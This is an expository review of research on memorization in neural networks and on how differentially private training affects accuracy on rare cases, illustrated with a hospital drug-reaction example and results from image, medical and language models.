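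Few kinds of data are more sensitive than disclosures of suicidal thoughts. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who told a chatbot about her suicidal thoughts but not her therapist, her parents or her best friend. If a model repeated such a disclosure to a stranger, the harm could be grave, even if memorizing it also helped the model recognize someone else in danger. People who fear exposure may also stop confiding in the chatbot, which would then have no warning signs to recognize.

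## What memorized examples contribute in trained models

Feldman's theorem describes an idealized setting with separate subpopulations, and Li and colleagues caution that results of this kind may not apply to more typical data sets. Researchers have tested the idea on trained models by removing memorized examples, discouraging memorization during training, and editing it out of finished models. These interventions change models in different ways and have produced different results.

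### Finding the images a model depends on

Measuring memorization directly means retraining a model many times without each example in turn, which for 50,000 images would take millions of training runs. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, needed only a few thousand, because they used every model to score every image:

1. They trained 2,000 models on ImageNet, each on a different random 70% of the training images. For two smaller collections, CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and MNIST (handwritten digits), they trained 4,000.
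2. For any one training image, about 1,400 of the ImageNet models had seen it and about 600 had not.
3. The difference between the two groups' accuracy on that image gave its memorization score, and the difference on a test image gave its influence there.

Their error bound implies that a score based on 2,000 models is typically off by no more than about 0.05. But the scores apply to models trained on 70% of the data. An image with one or two lookalikes in the full dataset will sometimes have none in the 70% subset, so the scores may overstate how much a model trained on all the data depends on that image.

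About 32% of ImageNet's training images scored 0.3 or more. These high-scoring images were a mix of unusual, ambiguous and mislabelled examples, as the theory predicts. Feldman and Zhang then looked for memorized training images that raised accuracy on a test image of the same class by at least 15 percentage points.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test images that depend on a memorized training image | 33 | 888 | 1,462 |
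| Share of the test set | 0.3% | 8.9% | 2.9% |
| Test images that depend on exactly one | 31 | 774 | 1,298 |

Handwritten digits vary little and MNIST has many examples of each, so its low numbers fit the view that models need to memorize when data is scarce.

More than 80% of these influences were below 0.4. Higher values nearly always came from near-duplicates or from photographs taken on the same occasion, which are comparable to two records of the same patient. If medical records behaved like photographs, the influence of 0.70 in the running example would be unusually high for records of two different people. A value between 0.15 and 0.4 would be more realistic, even for a record that substantially affected the model's prediction for the next patient.

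### What happens when those images are missing

When Feldman and Zhang removed every ImageNet image with a memorization score of at least 0.3, about 410,000 images or nearly a third of the data, accuracy fell by about 3.4 points. Removing the same number of images at random lowered accuracy by about 2.6 points. The memorized images therefore contributed more to accuracy than average, but the difference was only about 0.8 points.

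The memorized examples may not even be the most valuable third. *Scaling Up Influence Functions* (2021) describes a similar test on ImageNet, using an estimate of memorization that takes less compute. Removing the least memorized images hurt accuracy more than removing the most memorized ones. A model can lose one ordinary photograph of a dog with little effect, but it needs many of them to learn what dogs look like. The most memorized images also include labelling errors, which may make a model less accurate.

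Average accuracy is a poor guide to rare cases, though. In another experiment, Feldman and Zhang removed only the CIFAR-100 training images that strongly influenced at least one test image, which were at most 1,015 of the 50,000. Average accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.5%, but accuracy on the 888 test images that depended on the removed ones fell from 72.1% to 45.4%. Nearly all of the overall loss came from those 888 unusual images, which makes this the best direct evidence for the theory. The size of the effect is less certain because CIFAR-100 contains many near-duplicates.

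The pattern also appears in models trained without labels. *Memorization in Self-Supervised Learning Improves Downstream Generalization* (2024) reports that removing the most memorized images from an image model's pretraining data hurt its later performance more than removing random ones, both in classifying images and in estimating distances in a scene.

Removing examples from the training data simulates a deletion request fairly well, but it simulates privacy protection less well. A model trained on the reduced data still memorizes whatever unusual images remain. It also learns nothing from the removed images, whereas a private model might still learn the features they share with other images. However, differential privacy adds noise that can reduce accuracy on common cases, and removal tests don't measure that effect.

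### Discouraging memorization during training

In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) kept all the data and tried to stop the model from memorizing it. They gave each training image a random label in addition to its real one, and trained an extra layer to predict the random label from the network's final features. The layer can succeed only if those features identify the image, so the researchers penalized the network whenever the layer predicted correctly.

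The extra layer predicted about 70% of the random labels on ImageNet without the penalty, but did no better than chance with it. The penalty also raised the network's accuracy on new images by 1.5 points to 68.5%, though it lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100.

Becker and colleagues attribute the difference to how well the data cover each class. ImageNet has about 1,300 images per class and CIFAR-100 has 500. When they trained on smaller portions of ImageNet, the benefit disappeared. They also tried ImageNet-LT, a version that deliberately has few training images for some classes, and the penalized network failed to learn classes with fewer than 80 images. A method that raises average accuracy when every class has many images can therefore prevent a network from learning rare classes in an uneven data set, although this test used a penalty ten times as strong as the best setting for full ImageNet,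 and a milder one might have done less damage.

Near-duplicates explain part of the loss on CIFAR-100. The penalty did less harm on a version of the test set with the duplicates replaced. Some of the apparent value of memorization therefore came from recognizing test images that were nearly identical to training images.

These results don't show that a private model could match an ordinary one on ImageNet. The random-label measure barely correlates with Feldman and Zhang's scores (0.08 on CIFAR-100), because a network can recognize an individual image that it would have classified correctly anyway. Some of the memorization also moved to earlier layers. With the penalty, an attacker's accuracy at telling whether an image was in the training data fell from 64.3% to 62.3%, where random guessing would give 50%.

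### When memorization makes a model worse

Memorizing exceptions can keep a model from learning the right rule. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a model trained to tell cows from camels. Most of the cows in its training data stand on grass and most of the camels on sand. The background is easier to learn than the animal, so the model learns the background first, then memorizes the few cows on sand. It now gets every training image right, so training no longer pushes it to learn what a cow looks like. Bayat and colleagues prove that in a simplified version of this problem, a model can fit all its training data and still classify every new animal by its background.

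The hospital could have the same problem. Suppose 40 patients had the dangerous reaction, and 38 of them were in intensive care when doctors recorded it. A model could associate the reaction with intensive care and memorize the other two records. It would classify all 40 correctly but miss the next patient who has the reaction at home.

To counter this, Bayat and colleagues gave extra weight to examples that a model gets wrong when it hasn't trained on them. The table compares ordinary training with their method on four data sets. The "worst group" is the combination of label and context on which the model is least accurate, such as water birds photographed on land.

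| Data set | Average accuracy, ordinary | Average accuracy, new method | Worst group, ordinary | Worst group, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (birds on land or water) | 97.3% | 90.4% | 72.6% | 88.1% |
| CelebA (faces) | 95.6% | 92.4% | 47.2% | 90.5% |
| MultiNLI (pairs of sentences) | 82.4% | 79.4% | 67.9% | 74.6% |
| CivilComments (online comments) | 83.1% | 84.3% | 69.5% | 74.0% |

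The researchers used group labels to choose the final version of each model for these results. Without those labels, the worst-group gain on CivilComments shrank to about 1 point.

On Waterbirds, where memorization was also measured, the new method reduced it and improved accuracy on the rare group. If memorization were always the best way to handle rare cases, one would expect the opposite. But a water bird on land still looks like a water bird, so the model can learn to recognize it from common examples. If the only known signs of a reaction are in one patient's record, the model can't learn them from common examples. The method also changes which examples training emphasizes, so the lower memorization may be a side effect rather than the cause of the improvement.

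Errors in the data are another source of harm. Wang, Dziedzic and colleagues (2025), in *Captured by Captions*, studied CLIP, a model that learns to match images with text. It memorized pairs with wrong or imprecise captions the most, followed by unusual but correct pairs. Removing the highly memorized pairs improved the model's performance on later tasks, whereas removing highly memorized examples in the earlier image experiments had lowered performance. Captions from the web are often wrong, and memorizing a wrong caption doesn't help a model with other images.

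### Removing memorized text

Zheng and Jiang (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP*, repeated the removal test on text. They used DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, and trained it on three tasks:

- SST-2, judging whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative, with 6,920 training sentences
- SNLI, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, with 10,000 pairs
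- Yahoo! Answers, sorting questions and their answers into ten topics, with 10,000 examples

The researchers estimated each example's memorization score from a single trained model instead of training thousands. They calculated how the model's prediction on an example would change if that example had slightly less weight in training.

On SST-2, removing the most memorized 30% of training sentences lowered accuracy by 1.44 points, compared with 0.70 for a random 30%. That is about 26 extra errors instead of 13 on the test set of 1,821 sentences. Removing memorized examples also did clearly more harm than removing random ones on the other two tasks. The effect is in the same direction as in the image experiments, but Zheng and Jiang didn't trace the errors to individual training examples, so their results are weaker evidence that particular cases depend on particular records.

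The memorized sentences were unusual. Among negative reviews, positive phrases made up 36% of the most memorized tenth and 15% of the least memorized tenth. One of the most memorized first praises a film's "tremendous promise" and then compares the film to a leaky freighter.

In SNLI, some of the most memorized sentence pairs depended on rare synonyms, such as "keyboard" for "piano" or "iPod" for "MP3 player". The first pair of synonyms appeared twice in the training data and the second only once. Memorizing these examples is useful and reveals nothing about anyone, which weakens the second claim in the chain, that what a model memorizes is personal.

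### Editing memorization out of a language model

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) tried to remove memorization from trained models. Their method depends on the *loss*, a measure of the model's prediction error, and its *curvature*, or how sharply the loss bends as the model's weights move in a given direction.

For a single memorized passage, the curvature is high in some directions, because small changes to the weights can make the model lose its place. But different passages depend on different directions. In an average over many texts, each of these directions looks nearly flat, while directions that many texts use remain curved. Deleting the flattest directions should therefore remove memorized passages and leave general abilities mostly intact. The procedure for OLMo-2, an open language model with 7 billion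 parameters, was as follows:

1. The researchers ran about 20 million tokens through the model. At each weight matrix of interest, they recorded the signals going in and the gradients at the output.
2. They found the main patterns in each set of recordings. Every direction in the matrix pairs one input pattern, of strength μ, with one gradient pattern, of strength λ, and its estimated curvature is λ × μ.
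3. They ranked the directions by curvature and kept the highest until these accounted for 60% of the total.
4. They deleted the rest, in three of the model's 32 layers.

The method doesn't need a list of passages to forget, although the researchers used known memorized passages to choose the layers. The table shows some of the results.

| Task | Before | After | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciting passages from the training data | 99.9% | 3.4% | 3% |
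| Reciting historical quotations | 99.9% | 16.1% | 16% |
| School mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 67.5% | 44.7% | 66% |
| Questions about obscure people and things (PopQA) | 80.7% | 59.8% | 74% |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 78.0% | 64.8% | 83% |
| Trivia questions with a relevant article supplied | 76.0% | 72.0% | 95% |
| Evaluating true-or-false expressions | 76.4% | 81.2% | 106% |

Deleting the directions hurt the model's ability to recall facts much more than its ability to read them in a supplied article. Its scores on the logical reasoning tasks were 95–106% of the original. Arithmetic suffered most. In one problem about sheep, the edited model reasoned exactly as before and correctly reached 20 + 80 + 160, but gave the total as 220.

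The model's accuracy generally fell most on the rarer kinds of fact, which is the most informative result for rare cases. It remained about as good at naming a country's largest city, but its accuracy at naming a company's chief executive fell by 78%. The ranking by rarity is approximate because it comes from an earlier model trained on different data.

This supports the idea that rare facts rely on specialized parts of a model, but it doesn't show that they depend on single training examples. A chief executive's name, for example, usually appears in many documents. The edit removed directions in the weights, not the effect of particular documents, and some of those directions may contain fragile mechanisms for calculation as well as memories. The edit also did some general damage, raising perplexity on ordinary text from 19.0 to 22.8.

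Merullo and colleagues compared their method with BalancedSubnet, a more targeted one that learns from a list of memorized passages which weights to switch off. BalancedSubnet cut recitation of similar training passages to 6% while keeping 98% of the original score on TriviaQA and 90% on GSM8K. But the model still recited 60% of the historical quotations, which weren't on the list, and it often produced nonsense when given the start of a memorized passage. A developer can therefore stop a model from reciting particular passages without losing most of its factual knowledge, but removing memorization more broadly does more damage.

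Merullo and colleagues applied the same kind of curvature edit to an image classifier trained with random labels on 10% of its images. The edit reduced the share of those labels that the classifier reproduced from 81.6% to 3.5%, and raised its accuracy on new images from 67.0% to 71.7%. The researchers knew that most of the labels they wanted the classifier to forget were wrong. But a language model's rare facts are mixed in with useless memories, and the edit can't remove those memories while keeping the facts.

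Memorization and general ability may also depend on the same computations within a model. *Reason to Rote* (2025) found that blocking the intermediate results a model used to work out correct answers also impaired its recall of memorized wrong answers. This fits Ghosal and colleagues' argument that ordinary training entangles memorization with general ability. Editing a model is also not the same as deleting what it memorized, and Merullo and colleagues expect that memorized text could resurface with further training.

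### How far the results carry to larger models

Repeating Feldman and Zhang's experiment on a current large language model would take thousands of full training runs, so the evidence for such models is mostly indirect. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) did extend the comparison to language models by estimating how predictions change when one document is missing from training.

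Results from small classifiers may not carry over to large language models. DistilBERT had to memorize that an iPod is an MP3 player because its training data for the task contained only one such pair. That fact probably appears many thousands of times in a large language model's training data. The facts that appear there only once are much more obscure, and standard benchmarks are least likely to cover them. The general mechanism could still apply to these facts, but we can't use the 0.8 points from ImageNet or the 1.44 from SST-2 to estimate what a large model would lose.

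Several studies have reduced recitation in larger models with little apparent loss of performance. In *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning*, Slack and Al Moubayed (2025) fine-tuned models with 1.4 billion to 70 billion parameters and found that recitation often rose sharply before the models reached their best performance. Stopping early reduced recitation with minimal loss of performance, and adding a penalty during training cut it by up to 40%. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) reports that removing carefully chosen attention heads, the parts of a model that relate words to one another, also reduces recitation while preserving the model's ability to model language. Removing heads at random reduced recitation too, but in one model it cut accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage from 61% to 20%.

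*Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) describes a classifier that flags text a model is likely to memorize. Removing the top 10% before fine-tuning cut memorization by 41–50% on two data sets and nearly eliminated it on three others. Removing a random 10% changed memorization by 7% or less. No benchmark score changed by more than 1.7 points.

This last result can be consistent with Feldman and Zhang's because the two experiments measure different things. The classifier targets text that a model would recite, which the model may not need for any other task. The benchmarks also test common language and everyday reasoning, so a change of 1.7 points could hide a serious loss on rare facts. On CIFAR-100, average accuracy fell by 2.5 points while accuracy on the cases that depended on the missing images fell by 27 points. These studies are good evidence that developers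 can make models recite less, but weak evidence about whether the models would still recognize an unusual emergency.

Memorization can also mislead a language model on rare problems. *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning, One Token at a Time* (2025) estimates how much each step of a model's written reasoning draws on memorized text. Memorization scores were higher on unusual versions of a task than on common ones (0.48 and 0.43 in applied mathematics). Correct answers had higher memorization scores than wrong ones on common versions (0.39 and 0.36) but lower scores on unusual versions (0.44 and 0.47). The differences are small and don't prove that memorization caused the errors, since harder problems might lead to both more memorization and more errors. But a model that has memorized a common problem may well repeat that problem's answer when a rare one looks similar, much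 as a doctor might mistake a dangerous reaction for an ordinary rash.

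## What differential privacy costs on rare cases in image and medical models

Experiments that remove memorized examples don't measure the effect of the noise that differential privacy adds. Measuring how much differential privacy worsens performance on rare cases therefore requires experiments that use private training.

### One update of DP-SGD

At each step of ordinary training, the computer draws a random batch of examples and works out a gradient for each one, meaning the adjustment to the model's parameters that would most reduce the error on that example. It then moves the parameters a small step along the average gradient. De, Berrada and colleagues (2022), in *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale*, describe how DP-SGD changes this step:

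update = step size × [ (1/B) × sum of clipped gradients + (σC/B) × random noise ]

B is the number of examples in the batch. Clipping shortens any gradient longer than C to length C. The noise is drawn separately for each parameter, and σ sets its strength.

Suppose the hospital draws batches of 500 from its 50,000 records, with C = 1 and σ = 1. One update might go like this:

1. The batch happens to include the patient with the rare reaction. The model is badly wrong about her, so her gradient has a length of 12. The batch also includes 100 patients with a common rash, whose gradients have a length of 3.
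2. Clipping shortens all these gradients to 1. Hers loses 92% of its length and theirs lose 67%.
3. Dividing by 500 leaves her a contribution of 0.002. The rash patients' gradients point in roughly the same direction, so together they contribute about 0.2.
4. The noise in any one direction is typically about 0.002. Her contribution is no larger than the noise, while theirs is 100 times as large.

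Over the full training run, her signal is even weaker relative to the noise, because most batches don't include her. In 2,000 updates, her record comes up about 20 times and contributes 0.04 in total, while the noise accumulates to about 0.09 (√2,000 × 0.002). If five patients had the reaction, their combined signal would be about twice the noise, and with 20 patients it would be nine times the noise. These figures assume that the patients' gradients stay long and point in the same direction, which is only partly true of real gradients. These settings give an ε of about 3 if δ is one in 100,000.

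More generally, if k of n patients share the reaction and training takes T updates,

signal ÷ noise = k × B√T / (σn)

*Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification* (Berrada, De and colleagues, 2023) uses B√T/(σn) as a rough guide to ε, where B is the batch size, T the number of updates, σ the noise level and n the number of training examples. The exact value also depends on δ. For a singleton (k = 1), changing the batch size, noise or number of updates to make her signal clearer also tends to raise ε. For a reaction shared by 500 patients, the signal can be 500 times clearer at the same ε. A loss of accuracy on singletons is therefore hard to avoid under a strict guarantee, while a loss on a group of hundreds is more likely to come from the training method and might be removed by a better one.

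### Unusual images in theory and in tests

In *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) analyse how clipping and noise affect a small image classifier. Each artificial image has two patches. One contains its class's signal, which is identical in every image of that class. The other contains a random pattern whose statistics differ between classes. The classifier can learn the signal, or it can memorize patterns from training images and match them to similar patterns in new images. The long tail consists of the images that most strongly match the memorized patterns.

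The paper derives one limit on the error for all images and another for the long tail. The strength of the learned signal grows in proportion to the number of training images in the class, but the strength of the memorized patterns grows only with the square root of that number. Increasing a class from 100 to 10,000 training images therefore makes the signal 100 times stronger but the patterns only 10 times stronger. The noise added for privacy also damages the patterns more than the signal, by a factor of roughly √d for patches with d measurements, or about 32 when d is 1,000. More distinctive patterns lower the limit on the error when training is not private, but they stop doing so once enough noise is added.

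Both proven results are upper limits on the error, and a higher upper limit for unusual images doesn't prove that the error itself is higher. The experiments provide better evidence that it is.

The experiments all used ε = 8 and treated each image as the privacy unit. On artificial data, private classifiers were nearly optimal when the signal was strong but did badly when it was weak, even where distinctive patterns would have let an ordinary classifier succeed. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues ranked test images by how much each one added to the variation within its class. Private models were much less accurate on the most unusual images than on the least unusual ones. Ordinary models were about equally accurate on both, so the unusual images can't simply have been harder. But an image can be unusual by this measure without being the only one of its kind.

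### Early losses on small groups

In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019) made the digit "8" rare in MNIST by cutting its training images from 5,851 to 500, then trained a differentially private model at ε = 6.23, with the image as the unit of privacy. Accuracy on "8" fell from 97% without privacy to 77% with it, while accuracy on "2", which kept all its images, fell only from 99% to 98%.

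A random batch of 256 images contained only two or three 8s. Early in ordinary training, the average gradient for "8" had a length of 12, compared with less than 3 for well-represented digits, so clipping removed more of it. Clipping without noise still gave 93% accuracy on "8", so most of the drop in accuracy appeared only when the researchers added noise as well.

They found a similar pattern in 60,000 photographs of plants and animals at ε = 4.67. The private model nearly matched the ordinary one on large classes but did much worse on small ones. Reptiles were an exception, because both models recognized them well even though the dataset had relatively few photographs of them. The researchers had dropped the very rare classes to simplify training, so the smallest class still had 1,119 images.

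The 20-point loss on "8", a digit with 500 examples, looks like a weakness of this way of training. Feldman's bound for private models does not explain it, because with ten labels the bound already disappears at an ε of about 0.8 for subpopulations with three examples.

*Chasing Your Long Tails* (Suriyakumar, Papernot and colleagues, 2020) reports much worse results for medical models. It uses AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient with a condition above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On 112,120 chest X-rays with 14 possible findings, average AUROC fell from 0.84 without differential privacy to 0.49 at ε = 0.84. It was still only 0.51 at an ε of about 174,000, which formally permits almost any amount of memorization. A strict privacy guarantee therefore can't explain the drop, and something must have gone wrong in training.

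Their results for intensive-care records, which covered 21,877 hospital stays, are more informative. The privacy guarantee applied to single records. With a simple statistical model at ε = 3.54, AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.60 for predicting death and from 0.69 to 0.60 for predicting stays of more than three days. The model lost 69% of its advantage over guessing for deaths, the rarer outcome, compared with 47% for long stays.

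Suriyakumar and colleagues also estimated which training patients most improved predictions of death. Patients who had died helped most in models trained without privacy, but the far more numerous survivors helped most in private models. For Black test patients, privacy changed the most helpful group from Black patients to white patients. Standard measures of the gap between groups hardly changed, probably because the private models predicted poorly for everyone.

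### Large pretrained models

De and colleagues showed that much of the accuracy lost in early private image models came from how they were trained. They used larger batches, averaged gradients over several altered copies of each image before clipping, and averaged the model's parameters over successive updates. On CIFAR-10, with no other data and with privacy defined per image, these changes raised the best private accuracy from 71.7% to 81.4%, both at ε near 8.

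Pretraining made an even bigger difference. On ImageNet at ε = 8, a model trained from scratch reached 32.4% accuracy, although the classes average over a thousand images each. A larger model pretrained on 4 billion other images reached 86.7%, compared with 88.5% for the same model fine-tuned without privacy. The privacy guarantee covers only the fine-tuning images, so this approach protects privacy only if the pretraining images are safe to use without that guarantee.

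Berrada and colleagues extended the method to chest X-rays. They pretrained a model on 14 million everyday photographs, then fine-tuned it with differential privacy on two hospital collections, clipping each training example's gradient separately. The table and the results for the later X-ray studies give AUROC on a scale of 0 to 100.

| X-ray collection | Images | No privacy | ε = 8 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
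| CheXpert | 224,000 | 90.0 | 89.2 | 86.3 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 377,000 | 81.1 | 79.5 | 76.4 |

They also compared groups defined by combinations of age, sex and race. On average over 20 training runs, the gaps between groups were similar in private and ordinary models. They found the same for models trained from scratch on smaller data sets from earlier work, and concluded that privacy does not inherently widen the gaps. The finding concerns existing demographic groups, though, and they warn that it may hold only for groups above some minimum size.

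This is strong evidence against the general claim that private medical models must be inaccurate, but weak evidence about singletons, because even the smaller demographic groups contain patients with many different conditions, and common conditions dominate each group's results. A model could be equally accurate for men and women while missing every case of a disease that affects one in 50,000 patients of each sex.

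### How well pretraining matches the medical data

*Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification* (2026) reports that several successful techniques work with only some data sets and model designs, and that progress on CIFAR-10, a set of everyday photographs, doesn't transfer to medical images.

Tayebi Arasteh, Mohammadi and colleagues (2026), in *Differential privacy representation geometry for medical image analysis*, compared three starting points on PadChest, a collection of 110,525 frontal chest X-rays from 67,205 patients. The privacy unit was the image. They measured performance as AUROC averaged over four common findings and a "no finding" label.

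| Pretraining | No privacy | ε near 8 | ε near 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (labelled everyday photographs) | 88.8 | 76.6 | 74.5 |
| DINOv3 (unlabelled everyday images) | 89.5 | 77.4 | 75.6 |
| MIMIC-CXR (labelled chest X-rays) | 90.0 | 85.8 | 83.9 |

The choice hardly matters without privacy, but with privacy it determines whether the loss is about 4 points or 12. Most of the loss has already occurred by ε = 8, and the much stricter guarantee near ε = 1 adds only about 2 points. If the guarantee were the main obstacle, tightening it should increase the loss more.

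The researchers also froze the privately trained network and retrained only its last layer, without privacy. For the model pretrained on ImageNet, this raised the score at ε near 8 from 76.6 to 82.7, recovering half the drop from private training. The earlier layers contained useful information that the original last layer wasn't using. At the strictest privacy setting, retraining helped most with pneumonia, adding about 10 points for each of the three initializations.

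*The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off* (Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues, 2026) is a larger comparison, covering 591,884 X-rays from five collections. Moving from no privacy guarantee to ε of at most 1 per image lowered scores by an average of 17.8 points with ImageNet pretraining and 5.1 points with chest X-ray pretraining. The difference was greatest on the smallest collection, which had 12,000 training images. Under the strict guarantee, the ImageNet model scored 59.4 there and the chest X-ray model scored 90.5.

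These results seem to contradict the small losses that Berrada and colleagues found. On CheXpert, they lost less than a point at ε = 8 after pretraining on photographs, while the 2026 comparison shows a loss of 12.5 points from ImageNet pretraining at an ε of up to 9. The two studies used different model designs and sets of findings. Berrada and colleagues also pretrained on about ten times as many images, and they name very large batches as a main reason for their success. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues point out that hospitals rarely have access to very large batches, long training and huge public collections. The larger loss may therefore be closer to what an ordinary hospital would get, even if others can do better.

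Training fewer parameters is a less demanding remedy, because DP-SGD adds noise to each parameter it trains. The researchers tried LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters. For the model pretrained on X-rays, LoRA roughly halved the remaining loss on two collections at the strict setting.

X-ray pretraining worked well because the model had already learned to recognize the same findings from another hospital's patients before private training began. It then needed only small adjustments, which noise disturbs less. A rare disease or reaction that is missing from the pretraining data would not benefit in this way. The patients in the pretraining data also need privacy protection. Pretraining with differential privacy, at ε = 7.93, lowered scores by about 5 more points but still beat ImageNet pretraining in every private comparison.

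These studies also make the task easier by using the image, not the patient, as the privacy unit. One of the five collections has 112,120 images from 30,805 patients, an average of 3.6 per patient. If ε is 8 per image, a patient with four images could in the worst case have an ε of 32. A guarantee for each patient would probably reduce accuracy more than these studies report.

### Results by diagnosis

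A test set can show a loss of accuracy on rare cases only if it contains them. The PadChest test set has 22,045 images, so a finding that appears in one image in 50,000 would probably be absent. The 120,068 test images in the larger comparison would include only two or three examples. Measuring accuracy on such a finding would require a test set built for that purpose.

Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Privacy for Deep Learning in Medicine*, reviewed 74 studies and found that most did not check for uneven losses across patient groups. Where studies did report differences, the effects of differential privacy varied with the type of data and the task.

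The ordinary model of Suriyakumar and colleagues recognized hernia better than any other finding, with an AUROC of 0.98. Under privacy, their best result for any finding was 0.54, so hernia fell to 0.54 or lower. Hernia is the rarest of the 14 findings, appearing in about one image in 500, but its rarity can't explain the drop because the common findings fell to chance as well.

A study of speech recordings from 2,839 people is more reassuring. *Differential privacy enables fair and accurate AI-based analysis of speech disorders* (Tayebi Arasteh, Lotfinia and colleagues, 2024) reports that at ε = 7.51, AUROC fell by only 0.85 to 1.97 points across three diagnoses and healthy speakers, although the average error rate rose from 0.9% to 4.7%. The smallest group had 248 training speakers, so none of the diagnoses was rare in the data. The privacy guarantee was also weaker than ε alone suggests,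 because δ was 0.001, about twice the reciprocal of the number of training speakers.

Ziller, Mueller and colleagues (2023) tested harder tasks on three datasets in *Reconciling AI Performance and Data Reconstruction Resilience for Medical Imaging*. RadImageNet has 1.3 million scans in 165 classes of very uneven size, and HAM10000 has 10,000 photographs of skin lesions. The score for both is a correlation between predicted and true classes. The third dataset has 131 CT scans, on which the model must outline the liver and any tumours, and the score measures overlap with the correct outline. All scores are out of 100.

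| Task | No privacy | ε of a billion or more | ε = 8 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying scans (RadImageNet) | 71.8 | 70.8 | 68.8 | 65.0 |
| Identifying urgent skin lesions (HAM10000) | 51.7 | 52.0 | 37.5 | 15.6 |
| Outlining the liver | 91.6 | 91.2 | 74.7 | 42.8 |
| Outlining tumours | 28.4 | 29.7 | 3.0 | 1.0 |

Performance on RadImageNet drops only slightly at ε = 8, but a single score for 165 classes might not show complete failure on the rarest. The skin-lesion test can't show this either, because the researchers merged seven kinds of lesion into two groups based on whether they needed immediate treatment.

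The tumour result comes closest to a rare high-stakes situation. At ε = 8, the model's score fell by 18% on the liver and by 89% on tumours, which fill only a tiny fraction of each scan. Evaluating only the liver would have missed most of the harm. However, a small target isn't the same as a rare disease, the data set was very small, and even the model trained without differential privacy outlined tumours poorly.

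These studies show that careful training and suitable pretraining can greatly reduce the accuracy lost to differential privacy on common findings, but none of them measures accuracy on a diagnosis with only a handful of training examples. The evidence on singletons still comes mainly from Feldman's theorem and the arithmetic of DP-SGD.

### The case for a loose guarantee

Ziller and colleagues propose keeping DP-SGD but allowing far larger values of ε. They see little practical risk from an attacker who already has a patient's image checking whether it was in the training data, and they think patients care more about someone reconstructing their images. Finding out whether an image was used takes one bit of information, whereas reconstructing it can take millions, so much less noise might be enough to prevent reconstruction.

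They tested this with an attacker who could alter the model and its training settings but knew nothing about the images' contents. The attack reconstructed every image when the model was trained without differential privacy and none when it was trained with DP-SGD, even at an ε of a billion or more. At that ε, the scores in the table are close to those without privacy. They conclude that training on sensitive data without any differential privacy is "negligent".

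This approach might help with rare cases by letting the hospital's model keep the patient's label without keeping her scan. If σ were 0.02 instead of 1, her clipped gradient would be 50 times the noise in each update that included her. The model could then learn the reaction from her record alone. The recovery of the tumour score fits this idea, although the study did not test learning from a single patient.

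At these values of ε, the researchers' own calculations show that the formal guarantee does not rule out a worst-case attacker reconstructing all of the data. The attack they tried never succeeded, but a better one might. The model may also reveal who was in the training data. If the hospital had trained it only on people with severe drug reactions, knowing that someone was in the data would disclose their diagnosis.

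The argument is weaker for short records than for scans. A record that lists a drug, an age and a reaction may contain only a few dozen bits, so an attacker has much less to reconstruct. Brown and colleagues' attacks, for example, recovered singleton records almost completely from small models trained without privacy protection.

Intermediate privacy settings work best with a lot of data. On RadImageNet, the model scored 70.0 at ε = 32, and a worst-case attacker could reconstruct at most 13% of the images. On the 131 liver scans, such an attacker could reconstruct up to 74% at ε = 20, and the tumour score was still only 5.6.

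Another option is to weaken the guarantee only for patients with unusual conditions, much as Feldman suggests for groups that lose the most accuracy. Suriyakumar and colleagues reject this for health care because they argue it would make minority patients choose between worse predictions and a greater risk of exposure, for example of a past abortion, when many already have reason to distrust medical institutions. They recommend research on tracking each patient's actual privacy loss instead of assuming the worst case for everyone. That could leave more of the privacy budget for patients whose gradients are usually short. It would help the patient with the rare reaction less, because her gradients reach the clipping limit, so her actual loss is already close to the worst case.

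## What differential privacy costs on rare facts in language models

Researchers can test rare cases more directly in language models than in X-ray classifiers. They can invent a fact, choose how often it appears in the training text, and then ask the model about it. They can also see whether a model that failed to learn a fact leaves it out or makes something up, which matters in a hospital because a made-up reassurance about a drug would be worse than no answer.

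### VaultGemma

When Google released VaultGemma in September 2025, the one-billion-parameter model was the largest open language model trained with differential privacy from the start. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025, *VaultGemma*) trained it on a collection of 13 trillion tokens with an ε of at most 2. The privacy unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 words.

To test for verbatim memorization, they gave the model 50 tokens from each of about a million training passages and compared its next 50 tokens with the original. They detected no memorization, even when they counted outputs that differed from the original by up to 10%. Every Gemma model trained without differential privacy reproduced some passages.

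Differential privacy lowered performance more on some tests than on others. The table compares VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, a model of the same size trained without differential privacy. The last column shows the share of Gemma 3's advantage over random guessing that VaultGemma keeps.

| Test | Guessing | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | Advantage kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia questions) | about 0 | 11.2 | 39.8 | 28% |
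| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 25 | 39.1 | 61.0 | 39% |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | about 25 | 51.8 | 71.3 | 58% |
| Social IQa (everyday social situations) | 33 | 46.2 | 49.3 | 80% |

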